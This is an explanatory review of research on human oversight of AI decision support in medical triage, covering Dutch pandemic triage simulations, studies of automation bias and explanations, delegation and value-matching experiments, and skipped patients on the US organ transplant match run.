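Both studies used a computer simulation of an emergency unit during a pandemic, with the operator playing the doctor on duty. In each round, 16 patients arrive, and each has to go to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The 2025 version has three intensive care beds and six ward beds, and intensive care can't hold all the severely ill patients.

Clicking on a patient opens a card with a computer-generated face, a short medical history, and the patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Patients get sicker while they wait, and some may die before the operator gets to them, so time spent reading one card makes the others wait longer. At the end, a simple health model calculates which patients are still alive after a simulated day. Van den Bosch and colleagues do not claim that this model is medically valid.

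Participants worked through four rounds:

| Round | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | Decides for every patient |
| Decision support | Shows statistics and recommends a destination | Decides for every patient |
| Dynamic task allocation | Proposes who takes which patients and decides for its own share | Decides for the remaining patients and can change the division |
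| Supervised autonomy | Decides for every patient | Answers questions about priorities beforehand, then watches |

Dynamic task allocation is meant to leave routine cases to the software and morally difficult ones to the operator. For example, if two patients have equal scores and only one bed is left, the software hands both to the operator. In the 2025 version, it also alerts the operator when a shortage forces it to give a patient less care than its rules call for, so the operator can take over that patient's case. Under supervised autonomy, the software settles these cases itself. In the 2021 version, it gave the last bed to whichever tied patient came first. The operator could ask for an explanation but could not intervene.

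### Seven health professionals

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports the reactions of seven professionals. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. Each spent about two hours with an interviewer and thought aloud while sorting the patients. They all did the rounds in the same order, from working alone to supervised autonomy, except that one missed the round with divided patients because of technical problems. On average they rated the realism of the scenario and its pressures at about 76 out of 100, though two thought the patients arrived too fast.

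The seven participants preferred the arrangements that gave them the most direct say. Five ranked advice first and six ranked autonomy last. The seventh favoured autonomy, but only if the human could overrule the software, which would have made it a different arrangement. The paper is inconsistent about how many preferred advice, also giving the number as three and as all seven. Four were interested in dividing the patients with the software once it was more mature, and they also wanted the survival statistics that came with the advice.

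The professionals liked that dividing the patients with the software was faster, but most found it hard to keep an overview. The software's patients competed with their own for the same beds, so they felt they had to watch both groups. Two simply relied on the software because they had noticed that it followed the priorities they had given it.

The professionals felt less responsible as the software took over more of the work. Their average rating of how responsible they felt for the patients' well-being was 4.58 out of 5 when the software advised them and 4.16 when they divided the patients with it, and they felt least responsible when it acted autonomously. In the last two arrangements the software applied preferences the professionals had stated, yet none of them felt that this gave them control. Van der Waa and colleagues worry that people who do not feel responsible for the software's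 decisions will not be motivated to control them. With so few participants and a fixed order of rounds, the drop from 4.58 to 4.16 could also come from tiredness or from getting used to the simulation. The interviews are better evidence than the ratings, because several professionals attributed their detachment to having no part in the decisions.

The software's explanations were available in every assisted round, but the professionals seldom read them. One said there was too much text, and another said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Two left patients with the software without checking its reasons because checking took too long. Afterwards, all seven called the explanations useful. A hospital that surveyed its staff on whether they valued explanations would therefore get a favourable answer, but it would not learn whether anyone used them during a shift.

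The way they treated advice is more worrying. They took it as confirmation when it matched their own opinion, and many changed their minds when it did not. They generally assumed that the advice represented what doctors would decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best." Another professional said this assumption was why he could ignore the explanations.

The recommendations were based on the choices of ten people without medical expertise, not other doctors. The researchers had asked these laypeople to choose a destination for each of the 16 patients, with no limit on the number of beds. The software recommended the most popular choice or, if no such bed was free, the next most popular. The professionals were therefore giving up their own judgement in favour of that of people who had not had to ration beds. They might not have realised this from the explanations,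 since one type only listed the five patient details that the laypeople had mentioned most.

Even so, the professionals said after the advice round that their decisions had complied with the guideline. Van der Waa and colleagues did not compare those decisions with a reference standard, so it is not known whether they were right. The software gave them little help with complying because it did not contain the guideline's rules on age or care workers in any round. Its advice came from the lay votes, and in the other two assisted rounds it combined the severity of each patient's symptoms with the professional's own preferences.

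### Twenty-one people without medical training

For the larger experiment, Van den Bosch and colleagues recruited 11 women and 10 men aged 19 to 47 (average 27), with higher education and an affinity for technology. They excluded anyone who worked in or studied medicine because they wanted a homogeneous group. Participants watched an instruction video and could consult a printed copy of the guideline at any time. They did the solo round first, then the three assisted rounds in random order.

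Overall, 54 percent of their decisions complied with the guideline, a rate that the shortage of beds kept down. Compliance was highest when participants divided the patients with the software, followed by advice, autonomy and working alone. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between autonomy and working alone. An experiment with 21 people can easily miss a modest difference, so those two may still differ. Comparing six pairs of arrangements makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance, and after a strict correction for this, the difference between advice and autonomy would no longer be significant.

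The rounds with advice and with divided patients also had the most survivors. The difference between autonomy and working alone was again not significant, though it came close (p = 0.06). Going by the test statistics, advice seems to have done best on survival and dividing the patients best on compliance. This is possible because the health model does not include the guideline, so a patient can survive a decision that breaches it.

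Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that teams comply best when the human has the final word. That is hard to reconcile with their solo round, in which participants had the final word on every patient and complied least. The results fit better with the idea that people and software make different mistakes and can compensate for each other's.

As an invented example, suppose that 10 of the 16 patients are routine cases and 6 are difficult. The software complies with the guidelines in 8 routine cases and 1 difficult one, and a hurried operator complies in 5 routine cases and 4 difficult ones. Working alone, each would comply in 9 cases. If the software takes the routine cases and the operator takes the difficult ones, they comply in 12. This gain depends on the software identifying which cases are difficult. If it kept the difficult cases and handed over the routine ones, they would comply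 in only 6.

### How much of the difference comes from the team design?

The solo round always came first, so participants had more experience in every assisted round. The practice session taught them to use the screen but did not include any triage, so they were still learning the guideline, the pace and how quickly the beds fill up while the experimenters recorded their compliance in the solo round. Some of the gain in the rounds with advice and with divided patients may therefore come from practice.

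Practice cannot explain why the three assisted rounds differed from one another, because their order was random. But it makes the comparison between autonomy and working alone harder to interpret. The software does not improve with the participant's practice, so a person who had already done a round or two might have complied better alone than the software did. A second solo round at the end would have tested this. The experimenters could also check whether people were still learning by comparing assisted rounds that came second with those that came fourth, but they do not report doing so.

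Each arrangement also had its own set of 16 patients, so everyone who worked with advice saw the same patients, and everyone who worked alone saw a different set. Van den Bosch and colleagues made the four sets similar, but small differences could still affect compliance. If the guideline required intensive care for five patients in one set and seven in another, three beds would limit compliance to 14 of 16 decisions with the first set and 12 of 16 with the second. The rates could then differ by 12.5 percentage points even if people behaved identically. Changing the order of the rounds does not solve this problem, because each set stayed with its arrangement. Rotating the sets as well, so that each arrangement had each set equally often, would have solved it.

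The autonomy round is also a weaker test than it appears. Participants made no decisions in it, they all had the same patients, and their copies of the software differed only in the answers they had given to a few questions about priorities. The round was therefore closer to one program run 21 times with different settings than to 21 tests of autonomy. If the program's formula gave a different result from the ambulance nurse's judgement of a patient, the same breach could recur across participants. Better rules might have made autonomy the most compliant arrangement. Software has improved a great deal since 2021, as the results on telephone triage suggest, although those callers were not competing for beds.

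The personal preferences in the software's scores may also have lowered compliance. The software used the same preferences when it shared the patients with the participants, which was the most compliant arrangement, but they may have lowered compliance more under autonomy, where the software decided for every patient and did not hand back close calls. The experimenters could have tested this without participants by removing the preferences and running the software on the same patients. That would also have shown how well software that followed only the guideline would have complied, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

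All the compliance figures also depend on the ambulance nurse's verdicts, which took no account of free beds. If he was too strict about everyone, every round's rate would be too low, but the ranking might not change. The ranking could change if his mistakes affected one arrangement more than another. For example, participants who worked with advice or divided the patients may have adapted better to a shortage of beds, and his verdicts would have counted some of those sensible adaptations as breaches.

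Van den Bosch and colleagues note further limits. Participants chose the order in which they saw patients, so two people in the same round could face quite different situations by the tenth patient. The patient cards may have been too abstract for participants to feel the moral weight of their decisions. The researchers also consider the sample small, suspect that people with medical training and triage experience might control the software better, and warn against assuming that the results apply to medicine.

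It is hard to predict whether clinicians would benefit more or less from the software. When Abma and colleagues had hospital teams apply the real Dutch protocol without AI, intensive care specialists often had the most say because they were the most experienced at predicting how critically ill patients would do. Advice that helps a 27-year-old with no medical training may add nothing to what such a specialist knows. The real protocol also requires a team of at least three doctors, so the experiment's solo round does not match how Dutch hospitals would have worked in code black.

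### What participants felt, and whether their values mattered

Van den Bosch and colleagues write in their abstract that participants felt more engaged and could exercise more control when they received advice from the AI or divided the patients with it. Some evidence supports the claim about engagement. Participants liked supervised autonomy least and found it less believable than the other assisted rounds, and several told the experiment leader that they felt less involved.

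The participants' own ratings do not support the claim about control, since they did not differ significantly between the four rounds. After each round, the experimenters also showed participants four of their patients again and asked how content they were with the decisions. Contentment was lowest under autonomy, but this difference was not significant either. The abstract's claim must therefore rest on the compliance results and on the fact that participants could not intervene when the software was autonomous.

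The ratings are weak evidence in either direction, because none of the four statements about control mentions the software. They cover difficulty keeping an overview, time pressure, whether the participant made appropriate decisions, and whether those decisions led to a good distribution of care. It isn't clear what "my decisions" refers to under autonomy. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that someone who watched the software fill the beds sensibly might agree with the last statement despite having controlled nothing.

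Moral load, the study's term for the effort of thinking about and applying moral principles, was significantly lower under autonomy than in each of the other rounds. This was almost inevitable, because two of the questionnaire's four statements are about having had to make difficult or unwelcome choices and another is about feeling uncomfortable with one's choices. People who made no choices can hardly agree with these statements. Still, the finding matches what the health professionals said in the interviews. A lighter load could be welcome on a hard night shift, but it could equally mean that the operator has stopped thinking about the patients.

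The experimenters also tested whether personal values influenced the decisions. If a participant had said that married people should have priority, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0 and home −1. The averages for the four rounds ranged from −0.22 to +0.12 and overall did not differ significantly from zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues think this is most likely because a few blunt questions failed to capture what people value.

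That explanation is incomplete, because under autonomy the software calculated its decisions partly from those same answers. Even if the answers were shallow, the decisions should have matched them at least slightly, yet the average score was −0.14. One possible reason is that severity far outweighs personal preferences in the software's formula, so preferences change where a patient is sent only in close cases. The scoring may also have lowered the average, because more patients go home than to intensive care. A participant whose preferences favoured all 16 patients could fill every bed and still score (3 − 7) ÷ 16 = −0.25. The result therefore does not show that participants set their values aside to follow the guideline.

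### Later studies with clinicians and other operators

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with clinicians and scored their compliance. The closest later study, *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), is about advice. In it, 32 physicians at a Vienna hospital received the records of 59 real, critically ill patients. They estimated each patient's chance of survival in intensive care, saw an estimate from what they believed was one of two AI systems, and revised their own. Then they chose between intensive care and palliative care, knowing that a pandemic had made beds scarce.

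To measure the effect of the advice, the researchers calculated how far each physician moved towards it:

weight on advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

A physician who starts at 40 percent, sees advice of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent has moved half the distance to the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. The median weight was 0.33, or a shift of 4 percentage points towards the advice. Physicians kept their original figure in 30 percent of cases and typically moved halfway to the advice in the rest.

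Four points matter for a borderline patient. Each additional point of estimated survival multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16, so four points would raise a patient's chance of getting a bed from 50 to about 64 percent. The physicians followed the advice to this extent even though they rated their trust in the software at only 4 out of 10. Residents and fully qualified specialists did not differ significantly in how much they changed their estimates.

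The two supposed AI systems gave identical estimates, but one also displayed the factors that had supposedly influenced the estimate most. Some of these factors were fictional, and the researchers had generated the values at random. Displaying them made no significant difference to how much physicians changed their own estimates. The Dutch professionals had blamed time pressure for leaving explanations unread, but that may not be the whole reason, because the physicians in Vienna took about three minutes per patient and the explanation was a simple graphic. When Laxar and colleagues asked them months later, the physicians remembered trusting the system with explanations more, rating it 7 out of 10 compared with 4 for the other.

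This study measures influence, not compliance, because the physicians had no set guideline to follow. It does show that advice changes the decisions of people who do this work professionally.

A later study, *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), also tested dividing the work, but in firefighting. Its 72 participants supervised two simulated robots that searched a burning building for victims. One robot kept more of the morally sensitive decisions for itself, and the other handed more of them to the human. The researchers preregistered their predictions and varied which robot came first so that practice could not favour either. Participants trusted the less autonomous robot more on moral matters, agreed more with how it divided the decisions, and scored higher on a combined measure of meaningful human control when working with it.

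Explanations did make a difference here. When the robots described the possible consequences of a decision, people took more decisions back for themselves, especially the most sensitive ones. In the triage studies, the explanations mostly described how the software had reached its answer. An operator with 30 seconds may find a warning that the next severely ill patient will have no bed more useful than a list of the factors behind a score. But the participants in the robot study were mostly young people with university degrees, nobody checked their decisions against an official guideline, and people who take a decision back may still get it wrong.

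The idea of building an operator's personal values into the software has gone furthest in military medicine. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) describes a test with 64 American military medical staff for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The researchers measured each person's triage priorities, then showed them decisions by AI systems that matched those priorities to different degrees. Participants tended to trust an AI more when it matched their priorities more closely, although the relationship was modest. When choosing which AI to delegate to, they picked one that matched their priorities over a standard one 85 percent of the time.

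The Dutch professionals, by contrast, disliked leaving decisions to software that followed their own preferences. This may be because they answered a short questionnaire and then had to watch the software decide, whereas the military staff saw the AI's decisions before choosing whether to delegate. Letting operators inspect sample decisions before their shift might make supervised autonomy more acceptable to them and would also give them a chance to spot breaches.

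Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran similar trials with military medics in October 2025. According to its March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics decided whether to delegate to what they thought was another medic, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The announcement includes no results.

Both military projects measure whether people are willing to delegate, which may conflict with compliance with a guideline. One of the priorities they match between people and software is "merit focus", the tendency to rank patients by how much they are to blame for what happened. The Dutch protocol and the AMA both rule this out. A medic with a strong merit focus might therefore be most willing to delegate to the software that would breach those guidelines most often.

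## Do operators notice and correct advice that breaks the guideline?

Operators correct some of the bad advice they get from software but follow much of the rest. They seem to catch more of it when it is easy to check. A recommendation that breaks a stated numerical limit is easy to spot, but when a program slightly favours one group of patients, each of its recommendations can look sensible.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into two errors. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as a triage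 doctor who gives the last bed to a 61-year-old on the software's recommendation while the file of the tied 59-year-old is open in front of her. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software did not prompt them, such as a doctor who never asks an infected nurse how she caught the virus.

People also reject good advice, which can breach a guideline just as easily. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for disease in the oesophagus disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 499 assessments in which a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians who switched to the AI's diagnosis were right 96 percent of the time, while those who did not were right 32 percent of the time.

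Simply telling operators to be more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject correct advice instead of accepting wrong advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, laypeople deciding whether they needed medical care often ignored wrong recommendations, especially from ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's advice did not make their decisions more accurate overall, whereas a good symptom-checking app did.

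### A biased agent in the pandemic simulation

In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (2023), Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues at Radboud University looked for automation bias in pandemic triage. Participants sorted patients with a software agent that gave advice and extra information about each patient. The agent gave sound advice in one condition and biased advice in the other. Participants made every decision themselves, so they could have cancelled out the bias by sending patients somewhere other than where the agent advised.

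Participants do not seem to have corrected the agent's bias. Van der Stigchel and colleagues call the study exploratory and conclude that people may not have enough control to correct an agent's bias. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), the Radboud thesis about the experiment, stated without qualification that participants were not resilient to the bias. The later paper's more cautious wording seems right for an exploratory study. The agent gave no explanations, so the study did not test whether they would have helped.

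A bias is harder to notice than an isolated mistake. Suppose a program takes a fifth of a point off every woman's triage score, which is the most that the gender term in the 2025 Dutch formula can subtract. Most women would still be assigned the same level of care. The few assigned a lower level would be borderline patients, for whom it looks reasonable. A doctor could check each recommendation and find nothing wrong, because the breach is visible only when somebody compares many patients.

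Doctors might not learn about the problem from experience either. In the experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, participants saw an AI's classifications of patients and then what happened to those patients with or without a treatment. Physicians, like other people, struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The researchers had not told them whether anyone had validated the system, and suspect that most assumed someone had.

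### How much wrong advice gets through?

Clinical experiments from 2025 and 2026 give more reliable numbers, but they mostly concern diagnosis and treatment. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (2025), a review of 27 papers on triage and resource allocation, found none that had tested an AI triage system prospectively in clinical practice.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using lightly altered records of real cases. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them. Clinicians handled three cases alone, then six with an AI system that scored each cause from 0 to 100. The system's errors were real mistakes made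 by a trained model.

For the conditions that the model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 percent of the time on their own and 50 percent of the time after seeing its predictions. On balance, wrong advice turned about one decision in eight from right to wrong. That is a serious loss, but clinicians were far from following the model blindly, since they still got half of the decisions right.

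*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI showed pathologists a wrong diagnosis 120 times, and their final answer matched it 93 times. In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI, so they gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 12 times. Counting every agreement with wrong advice would have suggested a much larger effect.

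In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when the software's suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 57 percent of consultations if they could see it and in 40 percent if it was hidden. Doctors evidently make many of the same errors as the software even without seeing its suggestions. The difference of about 17 percentage points could be due to chance.

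If a hospital tracks how often its operators correct software advice that breaks the guideline, a low rate may mean either that the software misled them or that they would have made the same mistakes alone. Better software would help in both cases, but a warning about automation bias would help only in the first.

The most encouraging result comes from intensive care. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment of 6,928 past patients. The system improved on the original decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. In an experiment, 228 American critical care physicians then made six complex decisions with the system's imperfect advice. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56 percent of the time.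 If they had always followed the system, they would have chosen it 32 percent of the time.

So specialists can improve on weak advice in their own field. But the comparison is with always accepting the advice, so it does not show how well they would have done without any. Allocation also requires a different kind of knowledge. A critical care physician regularly treats sepsis but may never have applied a rule about generations or reserved beds.

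### Do explanations help?

Explanations, the usual remedy for automation bias, have a poor record. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

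*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) indicates how that could happen. In this experiment, 46 physicians answered clinical questions with 71 percent accuracy alone and 83 percent accuracy with a language model. Some of the model's advice included a supporting citation. The table shows how often physicians changed their answer when the model disagreed with them.

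| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: adopted the advice | 8% | 65% |

Physicians were much more likely to change their minds when there was a citation, but worse at telling when they should. They were 26 percentage points more likely to adopt good advice than bad without a citation, but only 12 points more likely with one. The citations may not have caused all of these differences, because the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, and people who already believe a claim tend to find its source convincing.

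Taken at face value, the figures show that a citation adds 43 points to the uptake of right advice and 57 to the uptake of wrong advice, so it improves decisions overall if the model is right in more than 57 percent of the disagreements. The better the software, the more a hospital would gain overall from persuasive advice, but its operators would catch fewer of the remaining breaches.

Allocation software that quotes a clause of the guideline beside each recommendation could easily make wrong advice look compliant, even if the program had put the patient in the wrong age band. An explanation is more useful if it sends operators back to the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that explanations people could verify helped them check the evidence in chest X-rays, in an experiment where a quarter of the advice was wrong. In triage,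 that could mean showing both patients' dates of birth next to the age rule, so that a doctor can see within seconds whether the program applied it correctly.

### Withholding doubtful advice, or softening it

Jabbour and colleagues also tested the effect of withholding doubtful predictions. Half of their clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The researchers could do this because they already knew the right answers, but a hospital would need software that can detect when its predictions are likely to be wrong.

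Even with this advantage, hiding the wrong predictions only partly restored accuracy. Clinicians who saw the message left more conditions untreated than they did when working alone, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They had all ticked a box confirming that the hidden prediction could be positive or negative for the condition, but perhaps they still took the missing score as a sign that nothing was wrong.

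This matters for dynamic task allocation, in which the software hands difficult patients back to the operator. If triage doctors reacted as these clinicians did, they would send too few of those patients to intensive care, and a borderline patient would be worse off because the software gave no advice. The danger may be small in triage, since the Dutch volunteers complied best under this arrangement, but their study did not measure whether the volunteers undertreated the patients the software handed back.

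Another approach is to give information without recommending anything. In an earlier experiment, *Just Following AI Orders*, Adam and colleagues asked clinicians and laypeople whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same bias appeared only as a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed unbiased. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* gives the example of job applications, where a program could recommend rejecting an applicant or only note a possible lack of experience.

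Sivaraman and colleagues found the opposite. Physicians chose the best treatment 43 percent of the time with less prescriptive advice and 56 percent of the time with plain recommendations. The two findings are compatible if softer advice mainly leaves people with their own judgement. That judgement was already unbiased in the mental health cases, but in complicated sepsis cases a definite proposal may have given physicians something to criticise and improve. This suggests softening triage advice where operators know the rule and the software might be biased, for example where ethnicity could influence the decision. Softer advice is less attractive for survival forecasts, which doctors find hard to make alone.

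### Deciding first, and experience

A hospital could also make operators record their own decision before showing them the software's. Participants did this in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation. Correct AI feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. Deciding first therefore did not protect them completely. The Vienna physicians who estimated survival before seeing a supposed AI estimate also moved their estimates towards it.

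Operators who decide first can still benefit from good advice. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. If the log contains the operator's first choice, an auditor can also tell whether the software's advice led her to break the guideline or failed to correct a breach she had already chosen. But deciding first takes extra time, which a doctor with 16 patients and nine beds may not have.

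Experience offers some protection against following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
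|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those would have missed the difference between them. Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

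We can infer little about training from these figures, because years of reading mammograms don't teach people what errors a particular program makes. Experience can also make people too confident. In the oesophagus study, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI had suggested the same one. Training for triage would therefore have to mix good recommendations with ones that deliberately break the guideline, and count both accepting a breach and rejecting good advice as errors.

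Triage advice is easier to check than a diagnosis because part of the standard is written down. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor can check whether two patients belong to different generations much more easily than whether one has a 60 or a 70 percent chance of survival. She should therefore catch more breaches of an explicit rule than errors in a forecast, unless she is too rushed to check.

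### What makes people hand over a decision?

In these experiments, people judged one recommendation at a time. Under supervised autonomy, the operator has to decide before a shift whether to let the software handle every patient. The software's values then matter more, because nobody will review its decisions individually.

In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) studied such a choice at Arizona State University. The 132 participants, most of them recruited through a university, imagined that they were primary care physicians who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had 1 to 5 points for the severity of their condition, 1 to 5 for the profit they would bring and 1 to 5 for the value of the relationship with them. Participants had to collect as many points as possible. An invented guideline also required the relationship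 total to exceed the profit total by at least 10, and the clinic would lose a tenth of its clients for every point below that margin.

Participants first chose their own 13 patients. They then saw the totals for a selection supposedly made by a partner, but not the patients in it, and could keep their own selection or accept the partner's. Lee told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was automated. Half the partners met the guideline. The other half collected the same number of points overall but missed the guideline by prioritizing the wrong kind of points.

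None of the 66 participants whose partner had failed to meet the guideline accepted the partner's selection, compared with 39 of the 66 whose partner had met it. The number of people who delegated did not differ significantly between supposedly human and supposedly automated partners.

Participants noticed every breach, but the conditions were nearly ideal. They knew the rule, had just applied it themselves, faced a heavy penalty for breaking it, had as much time as they wanted, and could spot a breach by subtracting one total from another. A triage doctor who sees only a recommended destination has none of these advantages, except perhaps knowing the rule.

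Lee describes the rejected partners as having different goals, but "different" here meant that they broke the guideline. The experiment does not show that people refuse to delegate to a partner whose personal values differ from their own. Many participants had values that differed from the instructions. Thirty-eight of them prioritized severity over the highest total, and several explained that severity should always come first in health care. The partners with "aligned" goals therefore followed the experiment's rules but did not necessarily share the participant's values.

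### When the AI matches the operator

DARPA's In the Moment programme on battlefield triage studies the other kind of match, between the software and the person. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm (*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, 2024).

In the test by McVay and colleagues, military medical staff, most of them combat medics, trusted an AI more when it matched their priorities, and they chose the matching AI over a standard one 85 percent of the time. But the correlation between match and trust was about 0.23, so matching priorities explained only around 5 percent of the variation in trust.

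The medics had to pick one of the two systems, whereas Lee's participants could keep their own decision, and 27 of the 66 with a suitable partner did. Some of the medics might also have preferred to treat the patients themselves, so the 85 percent measures which AI they preferred, not how many would hand a real triage over to an AI.

The larger difficulty is that what the software matched can conflict with guidelines. At least two of the programme's four attributes do: merit focus and affiliation focus, the tendency to favour patients who are closer to one's own military unit. A medic who favours their own unit would probably trust software that does the same, but that software would breach a rule like the Dutch ban on considering personal connections.

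Such preferences are common outside the military too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues gave 2,296 laypeople 19 hypothetical triage scenarios each (*Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, 2024). Participants openly discriminated between patients and favoured members of their own group.

Matching software to a medic's priorities also removes disagreements that would give the medic a reason to check the guideline. Suppose the medic's own priorities would breach the guideline in 10 of 100 decisions, and software with unrelated faults would also breach it in 10. If each patient has only one permitted destination, both would breach it in about one decision and they would disagree in about 18. If the software instead copied the medic's priorities perfectly, both would breach the guideline in the same 10 decisions and never disagree. The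 medic would be satisfied with the software, and a log of overrides would show nothing unusual.

In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Turek explained that the programme concerns decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. Ordinary evaluation methods compare an AI's answer with the correct one, which is impossible here. The programme instead borrows a technique from medical imaging, where radiologists may draw the edge of the same organ in slightly different places. A computer's line counts as comparable to the experts' lines if it falls within their range. DARPA also argues that fixed values would not suit combat, because situations and a commander's intentions change.

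This is a good answer for choices that a guideline leaves open. If the rules do not cover whether a fit older patient or an unfit younger one should have the bed, matching the software to the responsible doctor breaks no rule, and she may supervise it more willingly. But experts can disagree even where a guideline is clear. Doctors disagree about whether it should matter that patients are to blame for their illness, although the AMA has settled the question for its members. An AI that gave such patients lower priority would break the AMA's rule, but could still fall within the range of experts' choices if enough of those experts did the same.

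Turek's 2024 account also lists rule following and risk tolerance among the human traits that developers could encode in an algorithm. If the software matched an operator's rule following, a medic who tends to ignore rules would get an AI that ignores them. Under an allocation guideline, the AI would have to follow the rules equally for every operator and match the operator's traits only when choosing among the options the rules allow. Researchers could test how well medics accept that limit by offering them two AI systems, one that obeys the guideline and one that breaks it to fit their priorities more closely.

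## What happens when people must follow a computer-ranked list of transplant patients?

In the United States, a computer ranks transplant candidates on a list called the match run. In 2024, the staff who place donor organs skipped patients on this list for 19 percent of transplants from deceased donors, six times the rate of a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. GAO, the congressional audit office, counted 41,119 transplants from deceased donors that year, so staff skipped patients for about 7,800 of them.

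The ranking follows a fixed, published rule and uses no machine learning, so compliance should be about as easy to check here as it ever is. The government tries to monitor compliance nationwide.

### From donor to patient

The United States has 55 organ procurement organisations, nonprofits that recover organs from donors and find recipients under government contracts. When an organ becomes available, a coordinator at one of them enters the donor's details into a national matching system. In a separate match run for each organ, the system leaves out candidates who could not use it, for instance because of their blood type, and ranks the others by urgency, waiting time, distance and other factors. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking policy, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

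The coordinator offers the organ to the first candidate's transplant team. Boston 25 News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* explains that the team must decide quickly whether the organ suits that patient. If the team declines, the coordinator offers it to the next candidate's hospital.

Transplant teams often decline the organs they are offered, because the computer can find only possible matches and a surgeon may think the donor is too old or the organ is the wrong size. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist, cites a large study that found a 16-fold variation between hospitals in how quickly a patient gets a kidney, partly because some surgeons have more experience with difficult kidneys.

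The rules therefore give the surgeon far more freedom than the coordinator. A surgeon may decline a usable kidney out of excessive caution, but a coordinator who skips the same patient because she is sure the surgeon would decline breaks the rules, even though the patient goes without the kidney either way.

### How skipping became routine

*Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes the case of Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan who had waited nearly a decade for a kidney when an unusually good match became available in Texas. A hospital in Illinois had first claim on the kidney for a patient who needed several organs, but that operation did not go ahead. Marcus was next, at the top of the regular list. The kidney had been outside the donor's body for 10 hours and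 could have lasted up to 48. The procurement organisation let the Illinois hospital use it for any patient it chose, and the surgeons gave it to a man 3,557 places below Marcus who had been waiting for less than six months.

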